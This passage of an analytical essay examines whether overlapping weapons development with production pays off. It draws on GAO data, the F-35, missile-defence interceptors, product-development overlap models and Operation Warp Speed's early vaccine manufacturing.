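|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 8 at 50% | 2 at 110% | 62% |
| Sequential | 2 at 20% | 8 at 80% | 68% |

The overlapping programmes have lower average cost growth even though overlap raised the cost of each one. Cautious planning of this kind could explain why programmes with little planned overlap did worse in the CNA study. If managers instead overlapped mostly urgent programmes with new technology, the comparison would exaggerate the harm from overlap.

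Programmes sometimes run into trouble before development and production overlap. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* for 2022 describes the Air Force's Air-launched Rapid Response Weapon, a hypersonic missile with a compressed flight-test schedule. After two failed attempts at the first booster test, the programme paused initial testing to find the cause, and a further booster test later failed. The programme had also requested money to buy 12 missiles and planned to begin fielding in fiscal year 2022. Congress provided no production money and paid for more testing instead. If Congress had funded the purchase, the missile would have been counted as an overlapping programme in difficulty, even though its difficulties began before the overlap.

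### What the auditors measured

GAO's auditors list practices that should improve what a programme's managers know when they make major commitments, and they statistically compare programmes that followed these practices with programmes that did not. In 2018 GAO ran what it called an exploratory analysis of 15 programmes in production, and in 2019 it extended the analysis to 17. Of the eight practices it tested, three were associated with significantly lower growth in cost and schedule.

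Two of the practices depend on formal reviews. At a preliminary design review, engineers examine whether the proposed design can meet the requirements. At the later critical design review, they decide whether the detailed design is complete enough to build and test. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) gives these results, where a negative number means that unit costs fell:

| Practice | Growth where programmes followed it | Growth where they did not |
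|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design review before development starts | Unit cost −13.1%, schedule 11.6% | Unit cost 33.6%, schedule 46.3% |
| At least 90% of drawings released by critical design review | Unit cost −5.5%, schedule 10.3% | Unit cost 45.1%, schedule 50.3% |
| Complete prototype tested by critical design review | Schedule 13.3% | Schedule 43.2% |

These are large differences. For the early design review, the gap is 46.7 percentage points in unit cost and 34.7 in schedule. Defense One (2022) later reported smaller GAO figures for the same practice, 36% for cost growth and 31% for schedule growth, which still suggest a considerable advantage.

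The list of significant practices also changed. In 2019 it included showing that all critical technologies were close to their final form before development started. In 2020 the prototype test replaced that practice. Such changes are common when researchers test several practices on a small number of programmes. The early design review and the drawings were significant in both years, so those results are more credible than the result for the third practice, which changed.

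Even so, the practices may not have caused all of the difference. A team with a familiar design can finish its drawings sooner and is also less likely to run into trouble. An early design review may also lower measured growth by improving the original estimate. Suppose two missiles each end up costing $1.5 million. One team estimates $1 million before reviewing its design, and the other estimates $1.4 million after reviewing its design. Measured growth is 50% for the first missile and 7% for the second. The second buyer still benefits, because it decided to go ahead based on a more accurate price.

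None of the three practices measures concurrency. A programme can review its design early, release its drawings on time, test a prototype and then start production with most operational testing still to come. Glass would class it as highly concurrent, and GAO would credit it with all three practices. Another programme could finish operational testing before production but start development with little idea of whether its design would work. It would have no overlap by Glass's measure, but it would not have followed GAO's first practice. Overlap might therefore have little effect on average even if knowing too little when making an early commitment has a large effect.

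When GAO criticises overlap itself, it relies more on judgement than on statistical comparison. *Defense Acquisitions*, its annual assessment for 2017, warned that programmes developing hardware and software during production faced "undue cost and schedule risk". In 2022 GAO argued that a lack of knowledge early in a programme can persist into design and production. Both claims are plausible, and individual programmes illustrate them, but the correlations with design reviews and drawings do not measure the cost of overlapping production with testing.

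GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that combined cost estimates for 30 major programmes had risen by $49.3 billion in a year. The Sentinel missile accounted for over $36 billion of this, so the total is a poor guide to a typical programme. The expected time to a first capability had grown by 18 months. GAO also looked at seven programmes that had used the "middle tier of acquisition", a route for building prototypes or fielding equipment within two to five years. All seven had started with immature technologies, and none was ready for production or fielding when its middle-tier effort ended.

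A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reported that major programmes take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability. Of the 40 programmes that entered the middle tier between 2018 and 2025, 18 began with immature technologies. Eight of those 18 were still in the middle tier, and seven of the eight still had immature technologies. GAO recommended that programmes either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

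These counts suggest that a short deadline does not make an unproven technology mature faster. They are weaker evidence about overlap, because GAO does not compare them with the results of similar programmes that started with mature technologies. GAO's standards are also changing. In slides presenting its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment*, GAO contrasts traditional practices, designed for hardware and step-by-step development, with newer ones for products that combine hardware and software and are developed in repeated cycles. The earlier statistics come from the traditional practices, so they cannot show how well programmes perform when they repeatedly design, test and produce small improvements.

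### The comparison nobody has made

Cost growth is normal in weapons buying. In 2020, GAO reported that the Pentagon's 85 major programmes had together grown in cost by 54% since they began and were running more than two years late on average. An overlapping programme that runs 50% over budget is therefore close to the overall figure. To know whether overlap caused the overrun, someone would have to estimate what the same weapon would have cost under a sequential plan.

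Glass proposed a way to do this. For selected programmes, Congress could require the Pentagon to prepare a second plan with as little overlap as possible, and to update it as engineers learned more about the weapon. Concurrency would have failed if the updated plan showed a lower cost and no later delivery, and succeeded if it showed a higher cost and a later delivery. Congress had already required such paired estimates for multiyear contracts, which commit the Pentagon to buying a weapon for several years.

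The second plan would still be an estimate, and officials who favoured overlap might make it look slow and expensive. Preparing it would also take a lot of work, so Glass suggested reserving it for highly concurrent, high-priority programmes. But it would let officials compare two ways of building the same weapon, whereas Birchler and colleagues, writing 21 years later, still had to compare different weapons.

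## What happened when weapons were built before they were tested?

Good records from the F-35 fighter and the interceptors that defend the United States against long-range missiles show what officials knew when they committed the money, which averages across programmes don't show. In both cases officials planned to start production early, and tests later found faults in units already built.

### The F-35: trusting the simulations

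The F-35 comes in three versions: one for ordinary runways, one that can land vertically, and one for aircraft carriers. The Pentagon began development in October 2001, planning to buy 2,852 aircraft and reach full-rate production in 2012. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2017), it did so without adequate knowledge of the critical technologies or the design.

Planners of the F-35 thought digital design and simulation could substitute for flight results. FlightGlobal describes it as the first combat aircraft launched after a revolution in these tools, which defence officials expected to spare it the usual late discoveries of problems. The plan was therefore for its maker, Lockheed Martin, to deliver hundreds of aircraft during flight testing and for workers to move straight from building test aircraft to building production ones. GAO's auditors never accepted this reasoning,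 and in 2007 they urged the Pentagon to buy no more than 24 aircraft a year for three years, until Lockheed had demonstrated the basic flying qualities of each version.

The first F-35 flew in December 2006, so officials had almost no flight results when they committed money to the first production aircraft. In November 2010, a bulkhead in the vertical-landing version cracked after 1,500 hours of durability testing, although the aircraft was meant to last 8,000 flight hours. In April 2011, with production in its fourth year, GAO reported that the programme had still not fully shown that the design was stable or the aircraft reliable. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, noted in 2011 that the services were preparing to train pilots on immature aircraft, and that early jets would need structural changes to reach their intended service life.

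Late that year a panel of five acquisition experts reviewed the overlap. The Pentagon had ordered 58 aircraft and planned to order another 485 before testing ended. According to the panel's leaked report, quoted in Australian Aviation's *Too Much Too Soon*, the department had accepted early production because it expected only modest rework, but engineers were still finding faults "at a rate more typical of early design experience". The panel found nothing serious enough to justify stopping production but recommended holding orders at 30 a year until Lockheed could show the design was mature.

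In February 2012 Frank Kendall, the acting head of Pentagon acquisition, said that putting the F-35 into production years before its first test flight had been "acquisition malpractice". Production and flying actually began at about the same time, but his explanation matched the panel's. According to Breaking Defense, he said the Pentagon "didn't model everything as precisely as we thought". In 2006 the planners had plenty of simulated results but no flight results to check them against, so they could not know how far to trust the simulations.

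Four months after Kendall spoke, testers had completed 21% of the development flight tests. They had verified only 4% of the mission systems needed for full capability, meaning the sensors and software that let the aircraft fight. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2012) counted 63 aircraft under the first four production contracts. The Pentagon still planned to buy 365, for $69 billion, before development flight testing ended, far fewer than the 1,591 it had once intended to buy by 2017. Officials had responded to the bad news by reducing the overlap between testing and production, but not ending it.

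### When would testing end?

By the end of 2016 the Pentagon had contracts for 285 aircraft, 68 of them for other countries. The Marine Corps and the Air Force had already declared their first F-35 units ready for operations, with limited combat functions. The final software of the original programme, Block 3F, had reached testers in November 2016, nearly ten months late. The programme office nevertheless forecast that development testing would end in October 2017. GAO made its own forecast from the programme's past results:

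| | Programme office | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Mission-system test points completed each month | 384 | 220 |
| Test points added because of discoveries | 42% | 63% |
| Test points dropped as unnecessary | 13% | 10.8% |
| End of development testing | October 2017 | May 2018 |
| Delay | 5 months | 12 months |
| Extra development cost | $532 million | More than $1.7 billion |

A test point is a condition or function that testers must check in flight. The programme had rarely completed 384 test points in a month, but officials thought they could devote more resources to mission systems than before. Part of the difference in cost comes from GAO's assumption that operational testing would last until 2020. The Pentagon's acquisition chief had told Congress in December 2016 that development testing might run until May 2018. Testers made the last development flight in April 2018, close to GAO's forecast.

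The programme had made an optimistic estimate before. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing (2011), senators heard that the programme expected testing to finish 13 months late, while the Pentagon's cost-assessment office had predicted a delay of up to 30 months. The longer estimate already looked more accurate.

Production continued throughout the delay. Under the 2017 plan, the Pentagon would have bought 498 aircraft by the end of operational testing. If testing lasted until 2020, it would have bought 584, adding 86 that might need correction. Early production also complicated the tests. The operational testers were to use 23 aircraft, many of them early ones, and these needed a total of 155 retrofits before testing could begin. In January 2017, the Pentagon had not yet signed contracts for 20 of those retrofits.

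### The law on low-rate production

Under US law, as GAO summarises it, a programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production until initial operational testing is complete and the Pentagon's testing office has reported the results to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. As summarised, the law does not require the weapon to pass those tests.

The rule also allows low-rate production to be large. Pentagon regulations define the low-rate quantity as the minimum needed to supply test items, establish a production base and allow an efficient increase to the full rate. The last purpose can justify a large number, since a factory that will eventually build 150 aircraft a year has to work up to that rate by first building 100. *$21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans*, a critical analysis by the Project On Government Oversight, called the F-35's low-rate status true only "in a strictly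 legalistic sense", because Lockheed expected to build more than 90 in 2018.

The Pentagon approved full-rate production of the F-35 in March 2024, twelve years after the date it set in 2001. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reports more than 1,100 deliveries since production began, including 110 in 2024 and 80 in the first five months of 2025. Lockheed must therefore have delivered at least about 900 aircraft while the programme was still officially in low-rate production.

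Older programmes also scheduled large production runs early. Conahan told senators in 1990 that the Air Force planned to buy about 73% of the launch cars for its rail-based Peacekeeper missile before completing operational tests. A year earlier, the Pentagon's inspector general had suggested that the C-17's low-rate production amounted to a decision to start full-rate production.

The law also governs production rather than use, so the Marine Corps could legally declare its F-35s ready for operations in 2015, years before operational testing began.

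### Accepting jets that could not fight

The F-35 program then overlapped development and production again. Technology Refresh 3, or TR-3, is a $1.9 billion package of hardware and software that gives the aircraft more processing power and memory for later upgrades. Lockheed built aircraft with the new hardware before the software was ready. Test pilots found that the software did not start reliably and the radar and cockpit displays were unstable.

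The services at first refused these aircraft, so Lockheed parked them at its own sites and kept building more. By mid-2024 the programme faced having more than 100 jets parked, which officials considered too risky. In July 2024 they began accepting the jets provisionally, for training only, and withholding about $5 million on each until Lockheed met certain conditions. By May 2025 they had accepted 174 aircraft that could not be sent into combat. Programme officials told GAO they expected deliveries of combat-capable TR-3 aircraft to begin in 2026, about three years late.

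This decision differed from the original one because officials knew the software was unfinished and withheld money for it. But the aircraft had already been built, so officials could no longer choose to wait before production. They could only decide where to keep the aircraft and who should pay for the delay. Flying them at least gave pilots some training.

All 110 aircraft that Lockheed delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. Officials named TR-3 as the main cause, but parts were also short. In February 2025, the last stage of the production line lacked more than 4,000 parts, twice the historic average. Most of those shortages did not involve TR-3 hardware, though more than 1,600 did.

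### How much of the readiness problem is software?

The fleet's readiness has also declined. The full mission capable rate, the share of time aircraft can perform all their missions, fell from 38% in fiscal year 2021 to 25% in 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). The share of time they could perform at least one mission fell from 67% to 44%. Air Force officials attributed the decline in 2025 to new aircraft awaiting software, scarce parts, and corrosion inspections and repairs. GAO does not say how much each cause contributed, but the number of unfinished jets allows a rough estimate.

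If all 174 unfinished jets went to American units and none ever counted as ready, excluding them from an assumed fleet of 800 would raise the full mission capable rate from 25% to about 32%, and the rate for at least one mission from 44% to about 56%. Both rates would still be well below their 2021 levels. On these assumptions, the unfinished software accounts for about half of the decline. The real share could be lower if some of the 174 went to foreign customers, or higher because Lockheed delivered more such jets after May.

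Parts shortages and corrosion would then account for much of the rest. The programme office had underestimated how many spares the fleet would need, and Military Times reports that a 2025 Lockheed study found suppliers cannot make enough of 48 parts, including canopies. The programme office also admitted that it had failed to provide the equipment, data and staff for dealing with corrosion. A sequential programme could have made all of these mistakes.

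The rush to buy the F-35 caused some of its maintenance problems. The programme office said it had put early aircraft purchases ahead of repair depots. Continuous development also left several configurations in service, each needing different parts and maintenance. The overlap between development and production therefore probably contributed to the parts problem too, though nobody has measured by how much.

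### Was retrofit a small price to pay?

Defenders of the F-35 could point out that correcting finished aircraft cost little compared with the whole programme. In 2012 General Norton Schwartz, then head of the Air Force, said that "there's always going to be some retrofit" on a combat aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Slow Climb for the F-35*, Vice Admiral David Venlet, who ran the programme, had earlier said the cost of retrofits was so high that it took his breath away, but he too considered the problem temporary.

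Official estimates partly support them. The aviation reporter Drew gives estimated retrofit costs of $2.57 billion in September 2012, $1.75 billion in May 2013 and later $1.69 billion, of which $500 million was for faults that engineers expected but had not yet found. In 2017 GAO put the cost at $1.77 billion for 285 aircraft, or about $6.2 million each. The average F-35 was then expected to cost about $131 million, so retrofits added just under 5%. The real share was smaller, because early aircraft cost more than the average. Retrofits were about 0.5% of the whole programme's estimated acquisition cost of $379 billion, but the 5% figure is more informative because the programme total includes aircraft that had not yet been built and would leave the factory already corrected.

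The share also stayed low because Pentagon officials cut the overlap between development and production by buying fewer aircraft early. At $6.2 million each, retrofitting the 1,591 aircraft in the original plan to 2017 would have cost almost $10 billion, though the actual cost would probably have been lower because later aircraft usually need fewer corrections.

The estimates also leave out several costs. Those that Drew reports cover only American aircraft and reflect an agreement under which Lockheed paid half of the retrofit bill in four production lots. They also exclude production overruns, of which the government's share on the first 63 aircraft was $672 million, or about $11 million each. GAO blamed most of the programme's instability on overlap between development and production. In 2012 it estimated that retrofits to the same aircraft would cost $373 million. Defense Update's *F-35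 Costs Expected to Top Half a Trillion Through 2037* reports that the estimate for those four lots had reached $900 million a year later.

The official cost of retrofit leaves out aircraft that are never upgraded, even if they can do very little. In 2017 the head of the programme said that his office was exploring whether to leave 108 early Air Force jets as they were, because upgrading them would take money from new purchases. POGO estimated that those jets had cost between $14 billion and $21 billion, depending on which costs were included. The programme office replied that it knew of no such option under consideration and that its own analysis favoured upgrading the jets. Leaving them as they were would have increased the buyer's loss, even though the official retrofit cost would have fallen.

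By March 2025, Lockheed had requested permission for 830 different major departures from the contract specifications, such as parts that cracked or wore out too early, and 475 were still unresolved. Officials attributed the departures largely to the decision to overlap development and production. They told GAO that most were low risk but could not supply data to show this, because the details were spread across hundreds of documents.

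According to FlightGlobal, Lockheed argued that waiting would also be costly, because slower production would make the factory less efficient and force the services to keep older fighters for several more years. If that had cost more than about $6 million for each early aircraft, accepting the retrofits would have been cheaper on this narrow comparison. Retrofit costs were also far too small to explain the $163 billion rise in the programme's estimated cost between 2001 and 2012. GAO blames that rise on both the overlap between development and production and poor knowledge at the programme's start, and no one has separated the two effects. The defenders are right that retrofits did not make the F-35 expensive, but their figures are much less informative about the years when the services owned aircraft that could not do all of their jobs.

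### Interceptors that missed

A ground-based interceptor is a rocket carrying a "kill vehicle", which destroys an enemy warhead above the atmosphere by steering itself into it. In 2002 President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to field a first missile defence by 2004. To meet that date, the Secretary of Defense excused the new Missile Defense Agency from the usual acquisition rules until its systems were ready for production. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2013) explains that the agency therefore did not have to compare alternatives, or get a cost and schedule baseline approved, before starting product development.

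The agency delivered its first interceptor in 2004, two years before that type hit a target in a test. In 2004 it also committed to building an enhanced version, partly because some of the original components were becoming obsolete. The new components changed how the interceptor performed, so test results from the old version could not show whether the new one would work.

The agency began receiving the enhanced interceptors in fiscal year 2009, before their first flight test. That test failed in January 2010, and a second failed in December 2010 because of a fault in the guidance system. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2012) found that the agency had received 12 interceptors by the time it halted deliveries, and had used two of them in the failed tests. An investigation concluded that the design did not work as intended. A programme official expected repairs to the remaining 10 to cost about $18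 million each.

The cost of confirming the design by flight tests rose from $236 million to about $1 billion. Two years later, GAO's *Missile Defense* (2014) put the cost of demonstrating the design and fixing the interceptors already built at $1.309 billion. Overlap did not cause all of this increase, because a sequential programme would also have had to investigate the failures, redesign the guidance system and fly again. The clearest effects of building interceptors early were the repairs to finished ones, which cost roughly $180 million, and the disruption when production stopped.

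The redesigned version completed a flight without a target in January 2013, but later ground tests showed that it needed more corrections. In July 2013 a test of the older version failed. The enhanced version first hit a target in June 2014, more than four years after its first attempt. This was good evidence that the redesign could work but weak evidence of how often it would, because by the formula for clean test runs, one success rules out only failure rates above 95%. In May 2017 an upgraded interceptor hit a target that imitated an intercontinental missile.

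The argument for haste was that a limited defence would be better than none. North Korea was developing long-range missiles, and a sequential programme would have had nothing in place in 2004. Even an unreliable interceptor has some value, because commanders can fire several at one warhead. If each has a 50% chance of hitting and the misses are independent, four have a 94% chance of at least one hit. But if all four share a design fault, such as a faulty guidance system, they tend to miss together, and firing more of them adds much less protection.

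The argument is also weaker for the enhanced interceptor than for the original. By 2009 the agency had finished delivering the earlier type, so the country already had a limited defence. Early production also did not make the enhanced version available sooner. The agency had planned for it to be ready for operational use in fiscal year 2009, but GAO expected that commanders would not have enough information to decide whether to declare it operational until at least 2013.

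The agency continued to overlap development and production. It planned to build 11 more interceptors with new components, starting at least two years before their delivery in late fiscal year 2016. The flight test of those components was due only a few months before delivery. GAO warned that any fault found in the test could again require repairs to finished interceptors. A fault was a realistic prospect because every flight test of the system up to 2012 had led to a change in hardware or software.

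### The B-1B and DIVAD

A retrofit is possible only if engineers can find a repair that works, and they found none for the B-1B bomber's defensive avionics, which detect and jam enemy radar. Production and development began together, and operational testing started three years after the production decision of October 1981. Conahan said in 1990 that costly attempts to fix the system had failed and that the aircraft would not do what the Air Force had expected. By then the Air Force had received all 100 bombers. They could still fly and carry weapons, but it was too late to build any of them with a different defensive system.

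The Army began producing the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, also called DIVAD, in 1982, while engineers were still correcting problems. The weapon combined two 40-millimetre guns with a radar on a tank chassis, to protect armoured units from aircraft and helicopters. Operational tests later showed that it added too little protection to justify its cost, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it in August 1985, after the government had spent about $1.8 billion. The Army had received only a small fraction of the 618 guns it planned to buy, so it avoided paying for the rest even though the tests came late.

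## When does overlapping pay off?

Serious faults were still turning up in the F-35 and the enhanced interceptor after production had begun. Overlap is more likely to pay off when the early development work settles quickly and late changes are cheap. It is also much safer when nobody has to use the product before the test results are available, as was the case with the COVID-19 vaccines.

### What early production can teach

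Building early saves time and provides information. The Lexington Institute argues that starting production early exposes production problems while engineers can still correct the design, and that users who receive early units find improvements the designers missed. Glass adds that design engineers can help plan the production line, and that running development and operational tests together can save time and money.

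The Lexington Institute also counts the savings from later units becoming cheaper as workers gain experience. This argument is weaker, because workers in a sequential programme gain experience too, only later. A saving counts as a benefit of overlap only if it comes from something a later start would have missed, such as a change to a part that was hard to make.

One of its examples is the Littoral Combat Ship, a small US warship designed to carry interchangeable sets of equipment. Early deployments taught the Navy how to operate and maintain the ships years before it had the equipment they were supposed to carry, and the two shipyards lowered their prices. The article, apparently written in 2015, expected the equipment for all three of the ship's missions to be ready the next year, but the Navy cancelled the anti-submarine set in 2022 and did not declare the mine-hunting set ready until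 2023.

### How soon the work settles and what a change costs

In *A Model-Based Framework to Overlap Product Development Activities* (1997), Krishnan, Eppinger and Whitney set out conditions for overlapping two tasks when one needs information from the other. They applied their model to electronic pagers and car doors. In a simpler case, a designer draws a plastic casing and a toolmaker cuts the steel mould for it. The toolmaker can start from an unfinished drawing, but may have to recut the steel when the drawing changes.

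*A method for improving overlapping of testing and design* (Tahera, Earl and Eckert, 2017) explains the two properties on which the model depends. The "evolution" of the earlier task is how quickly its output approaches its final form. It is fast if the designer settles most dimensions in the first weeks, and slow if the big changes come near the end. The "sensitivity" of the later task is how much rework a given change causes.

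Lin's *Overlapping in Distributed Product Development* uses a mobile phone casing as an example of high sensitivity. Four dimensions determine the position and size of two slots. A change to any of three of these dimensions affects one slot in the mould, and a change to the fourth affects both.

Overlap saves time if the rework takes less time than the overlap:

time saved = (u − s) − r

Here u is the length of the earlier task, s is the time at which the later task starts, and r is the rework.

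Suppose the drawing takes 10 weeks and the mould takes 8, or 18 weeks if done one after the other. If the toolmaker instead starts after week 6, the two tasks overlap by 4 weeks. At that point, 10% of the changes to the drawing are still to come if evolution is fast, and 50% if it is slow. Each 10% still to come adds 0.4 weeks of rework for the toolmaker if sensitivity is low and 1.5 weeks if it is high.

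| Evolution of the drawing | Sensitivity of the mould | Rework (weeks) | Time saved (weeks) | Total time (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Low | 0.4 | 3.6 | 14.4 |
| Fast | High | 1.5 | 2.5 | 15.5 |
| Slow | Low | 2.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| Slow | High | 7.5 | −3.5 | 21.5 |

When sensitivity is low and evolution is fast, the toolmaker can simply start early. If evolution is slow instead, it makes sense to work from successive drafts and redo some work, although the company then pays for two extra weeks of labour to finish two weeks sooner.

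When evolution is fast but sensitivity is high, the designer can freeze the drawing at week 6, a strategy that Bogus (2006) calls pre-emptive overlapping. This saves the full 4 weeks, but the company loses any improvements that the last 10% of changes would have made.

Overlap makes the project longer in the worst case, when evolution is slow and sensitivity is high. Bogus recommends dividing such tasks if possible. For example, if the outer shell is final at week 6 but the battery compartment is not, the toolmaker can begin with the shell. The enhanced interceptor was close to this worst case because its guidance fault appeared late and was expensive to correct.

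Managers seldom have measurements of either property. *Concurrent Engineering Approach to Reducing Design Delivery Time* describes how to estimate both by interviewing experts, who may be too optimistic about their own designs.

The best time to start overlapping work also depends on how long it takes to coordinate changes. Lin simulated a phone project in which the designers worked in Shanghai and the mould-maker was more than 1,000 kilometres away in Shenzhen. The company usually asked for work on the moulds to start as soon as it had a first drawing. In the simulation, this was the fastest policy only if coordinating changes to the whole job would take less than about 15 days. If it would take 25 days, waiting until day 16 to start the moulds was faster. Lin took the inputs from interviews about a single project, so these thresholds may not apply elsewhere.

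### When the earlier task is a test

A drawing usually gets closer to its final form as the designer works on it. Tahera and colleagues point out that a test, by contrast, reveals how a design performs without refining it. Engineers may expect an engine to produce 190 to 195 kilowatts and learn near the end of the test that it doesn't.

Researchers interviewed eight engineers at a British maker of diesel engines. One of the company's tests heats and cools an engine at least 8,500 times to see whether the cylinder head cracks or wears. This takes about 1,000 hours, or eight weeks. Redesign often has to start before the test ends, because parts for the next phase take so long to order.

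The engineers expected to learn little in the first 28 days, since most fatigue appears in the second half of the test. They estimated that starting the redesign on day 28 might lead to 14 days of rework. By the formula above, that would still save 15 days compared with waiting for the test to end on day 57. But surprises in the final inspection could wipe out the saving.

Tahera and colleagues propose using the measurements from the first 28 days to build a computer simulation of the part. Engineers would check and correct it against another week of physical results, then simulate the remaining cycles in about a day. The redesign could start on day 36 with much less risk of rework.

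Unlike the F-35's planners, the engine company would check its simulation against the same engine on the test bed, and it had been running most of its test procedures for many years. But the predicted savings are the engineers' estimates, not results from a project run this way. Some parts, such as seals, may be too complex to simulate well enough.

In a separate simulation with invented durations, Tahera and colleagues compared running engine tests in sequence with overlapping them. In sequence, the tests took 29 days on average and never less than 25. With overlap, the chance of finishing within 25 days was 73% if each overlapping test had a 30% chance of causing rework, and 81% if that chance was 20%. The simulation left out rework that causes more rework elsewhere, so the real benefit would probably be smaller.

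### What completed projects show

Kathleen Eisenhardt and Behnam Tabrizi tested similar ideas in a 1995 study of 72 projects at computer companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. They compared two ways of working fast, a distinction later researchers have continued to use. Cankurtaran, Langerak and Hultink describe a "compression" strategy, which includes overlapping steps, computer-aided design and early work by suppliers, and an "experiential" strategy, which relies on repeated rounds of design and testing.

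Eisenhardt and Tabrizi found that repeated design and extensive testing were associated with faster development. Overlap and the other compression practices were linked to faster development only in mature parts of the industry, where companies already had a good idea of what they were building. Rewarding teams for meeting the schedule did not make projects faster.

In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Overlapping Development Activities*, Terwiesch and Loch (1999) analysed 140 completed projects in several electronics industries. Overlap shortened projects more when the organisation could resolve uncertainty early. This fits the model's prediction about evolution and may help explain the weak averages for weapons. If overlap speeds up some programmes and slows down others, the average effect across them will be small.

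Neither study settles the question. As in the weapons reviews, managers chose how much to overlap, and the samples omit abandoned projects. Both studies also measured development time rather than the effects of early use. An electronics company can overlap design with toolmaking and still test the finished product before selling it.

### Pershing I and Polaris

Some overlapping weapons programmes went well. According to Glass, officials approved production of the Army's Pershing I ballistic missile more than two years before field testing began, and the missile met its most important performance and deployment goals without significant delays or cost increases. Glass also reports that the Defense Science Board cited the Polaris missile submarine, the Minuteman missile and the F-5E fighter as successes.

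The Navy began the Polaris programme in December 1956 and sent the first submarine on patrol in November 1960. To save time, shipbuilders cut apart an attack submarine already under construction and added a missile section. The Navy also accepted a range of about 1,200 nautical miles for the first missile instead of the 1,500 it had wanted, and left longer ranges to later versions. It could therefore deploy a useful weapon before every part of the design met its final goal.

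Polaris still went into service with an undetected fault. In the 1960s, after the submarines had been on patrol for years, weapons engineers found that a safety device in the early warheads could jam, and that many warheads might have failed to explode. A programme can meet its schedule and look successful while an important fault remains hidden, especially if nobody ever has to use the weapon.

The Board chose its examples after the results were known, while it was recommending more overlap. The examples are good evidence that overlap can work, but little evidence of how often it does.

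### Vaccines made before the results

A new vaccine normally goes through small early trials and then a phase 3 trial, in which researchers compare illness among thousands of people who received the vaccine or a placebo. Companies usually wait for good results before they manufacture on a large scale. In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, which supported manufacture during the trials. It made agreements for six leading candidates before any of them had phase 3 results:

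| Maker | Agreement announced in 2020 | Value | First US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | 21 May | Up to $1.2 billion | None |
| Novavax | 7 July | $1.6 billion | July 2022 |
| Pfizer and BioNTech | 22 July | $1.95 billion | 11 December 2020 |
| Sanofi and GSK | 31 July | Up to $2.1 billion | None |
| Johnson & Johnson | 5 August | About $1 billion | 27 February 2021 |
| Moderna | 11 August | $1.53 billion | 18 December 2020 |

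The government carried only part of the risk. It agreed to pay Pfizer only for doses delivered after authorisation, so Pfizer and BioNTech would have borne the loss if their vaccine had failed. Some of the other agreements also covered development and trials.

Moderna and Pfizer both began their phase 3 trials on 27 July. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had announced in June that it expected a vaccine to prevent at least 50% of cases. In October it also asked that at least half of the participants be monitored for safety for two months or more after their last dose. Most serious reactions to vaccines appear within six weeks.

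By November, Pfizer's trial had recorded 8 cases of COVID-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in a placebo group of about the same size, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases. Pfizer applied for authorisation on 20 November, and the FDA granted it on 11 December. Within days, the government began shipping an initial 2.9 million doses, which Pfizer had already made. Manufacturing early made the doses available sooner without reducing what regulators knew when they authorised the vaccine.

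The agreements in the table add up to about $9.4 billion, of which up to $3.3 billion was for two vaccines that never received US authorisation, one from AstraZeneca and one from Sanofi and GSK. The actual loss was smaller, because the figures are upper limits and other countries used AstraZeneca's vaccine. Sanofi and GSK had to go back to earlier-stage trials in December 2020, after their first version produced a weak immune response in older adults. The European Union paid the German company CureVac €450 million in advance. CureVac found in June 2021 that its vaccine was only 48% effective, and it withdrew its application for approval that October.

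Rapid expansion also ruined batches of a vaccine that worked. In early 2021, workers at Emergent BioSolutions in Baltimore contaminated Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, and the company had to discard up to 15 million doses. A congressional investigation later put the plant's total losses from quality problems at nearly 400 million doses. The contamination cost money and delayed supplies, but those 15 million doses never reached patients. The FDA had not yet cleared the plant, and the Johnson & Johnson doses that Americans were receiving at the time came from the Netherlands.

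A short calculation shows why governments could accept such losses. Let p be the chance that a vaccine works, C the cost of making doses that would be wasted if it fails, and V the value of having good doses months earlier. Early manufacture is worthwhile if

pV > (1 − p)C

With a 50% chance of success, V has to be greater than C, and with a 20% chance it has to be more than four times C. The US economy produced about $57 billion of goods and services a day in 2020. If earlier vaccination raised output by just 1%, the extra output would cover a loss of $3.3 billion in less than six days, not counting lives saved.

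The formula leaves out harm to patients because the maker can destroy the doses if the trial fails. Leaving it out is safe only if regulators remain willing to reject the doses. Full warehouses give officials a reason to want approval, so it was useful that the FDA had published its standards before the results arrived.

Russia risked people's health as well as money when it registered its Sputnik V vaccine for use on 11 August 2020, after early trials in 76 people and before phase 3 had begun. Results published the following February reported 91.6% efficacy, but officials could not have known that in August.

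The American approach also left gaps in the evidence. About 22,000 people received Pfizer's vaccine in its trial, too few to be likely to reveal a side effect that affects one person in 100,000. In April 2021, US regulators paused use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine after six cases of a rare clotting disorder among nearly 7 million recipients. Delaying manufacture until phase 3 had finished would not have revealed the disorder, because the trial would have been the same size.

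### Short cycles and proven technology

GAO often criticises overlap in weapons programmes, yet Oakley recommended the methods of companies that practise it. Those companies use only proven technology in their products, so their parts are closer to final form when the stages overlap than many of the parts in a new weapon.

Throughout development, actual operators try the basic first version, which Oakley calls a minimum viable product. Designers, testers and factory staff work from the same up-to-date data. If one function threatens the schedule, managers can postpone it to a later version, much as the Navy did with Polaris's longer range. Software updates can also improve the product in later versions, and they usually cost less than rebuilding hardware.

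In Krishnan and colleagues' terms, proven technology makes evolution faster, and a small, adaptable design lowers sensitivity. Short cycles also limit how many faulty units a company can build. If a factory makes 10 units a month and a test reveals a fault after 30 months, the company has 300 units to correct. Testing the design within a six-month cycle would have limited that to at most 60.

A traditional weapons programme fixes its cost, schedule and performance targets before engineers have tested the critical technologies. If a technology then fails, managers cannot easily remove it, because the weapon has to meet the original requirements. Starting production early in such a programme adds overlap without the preparation that makes overlap manageable for the companies, so GAO's two positions are consistent.

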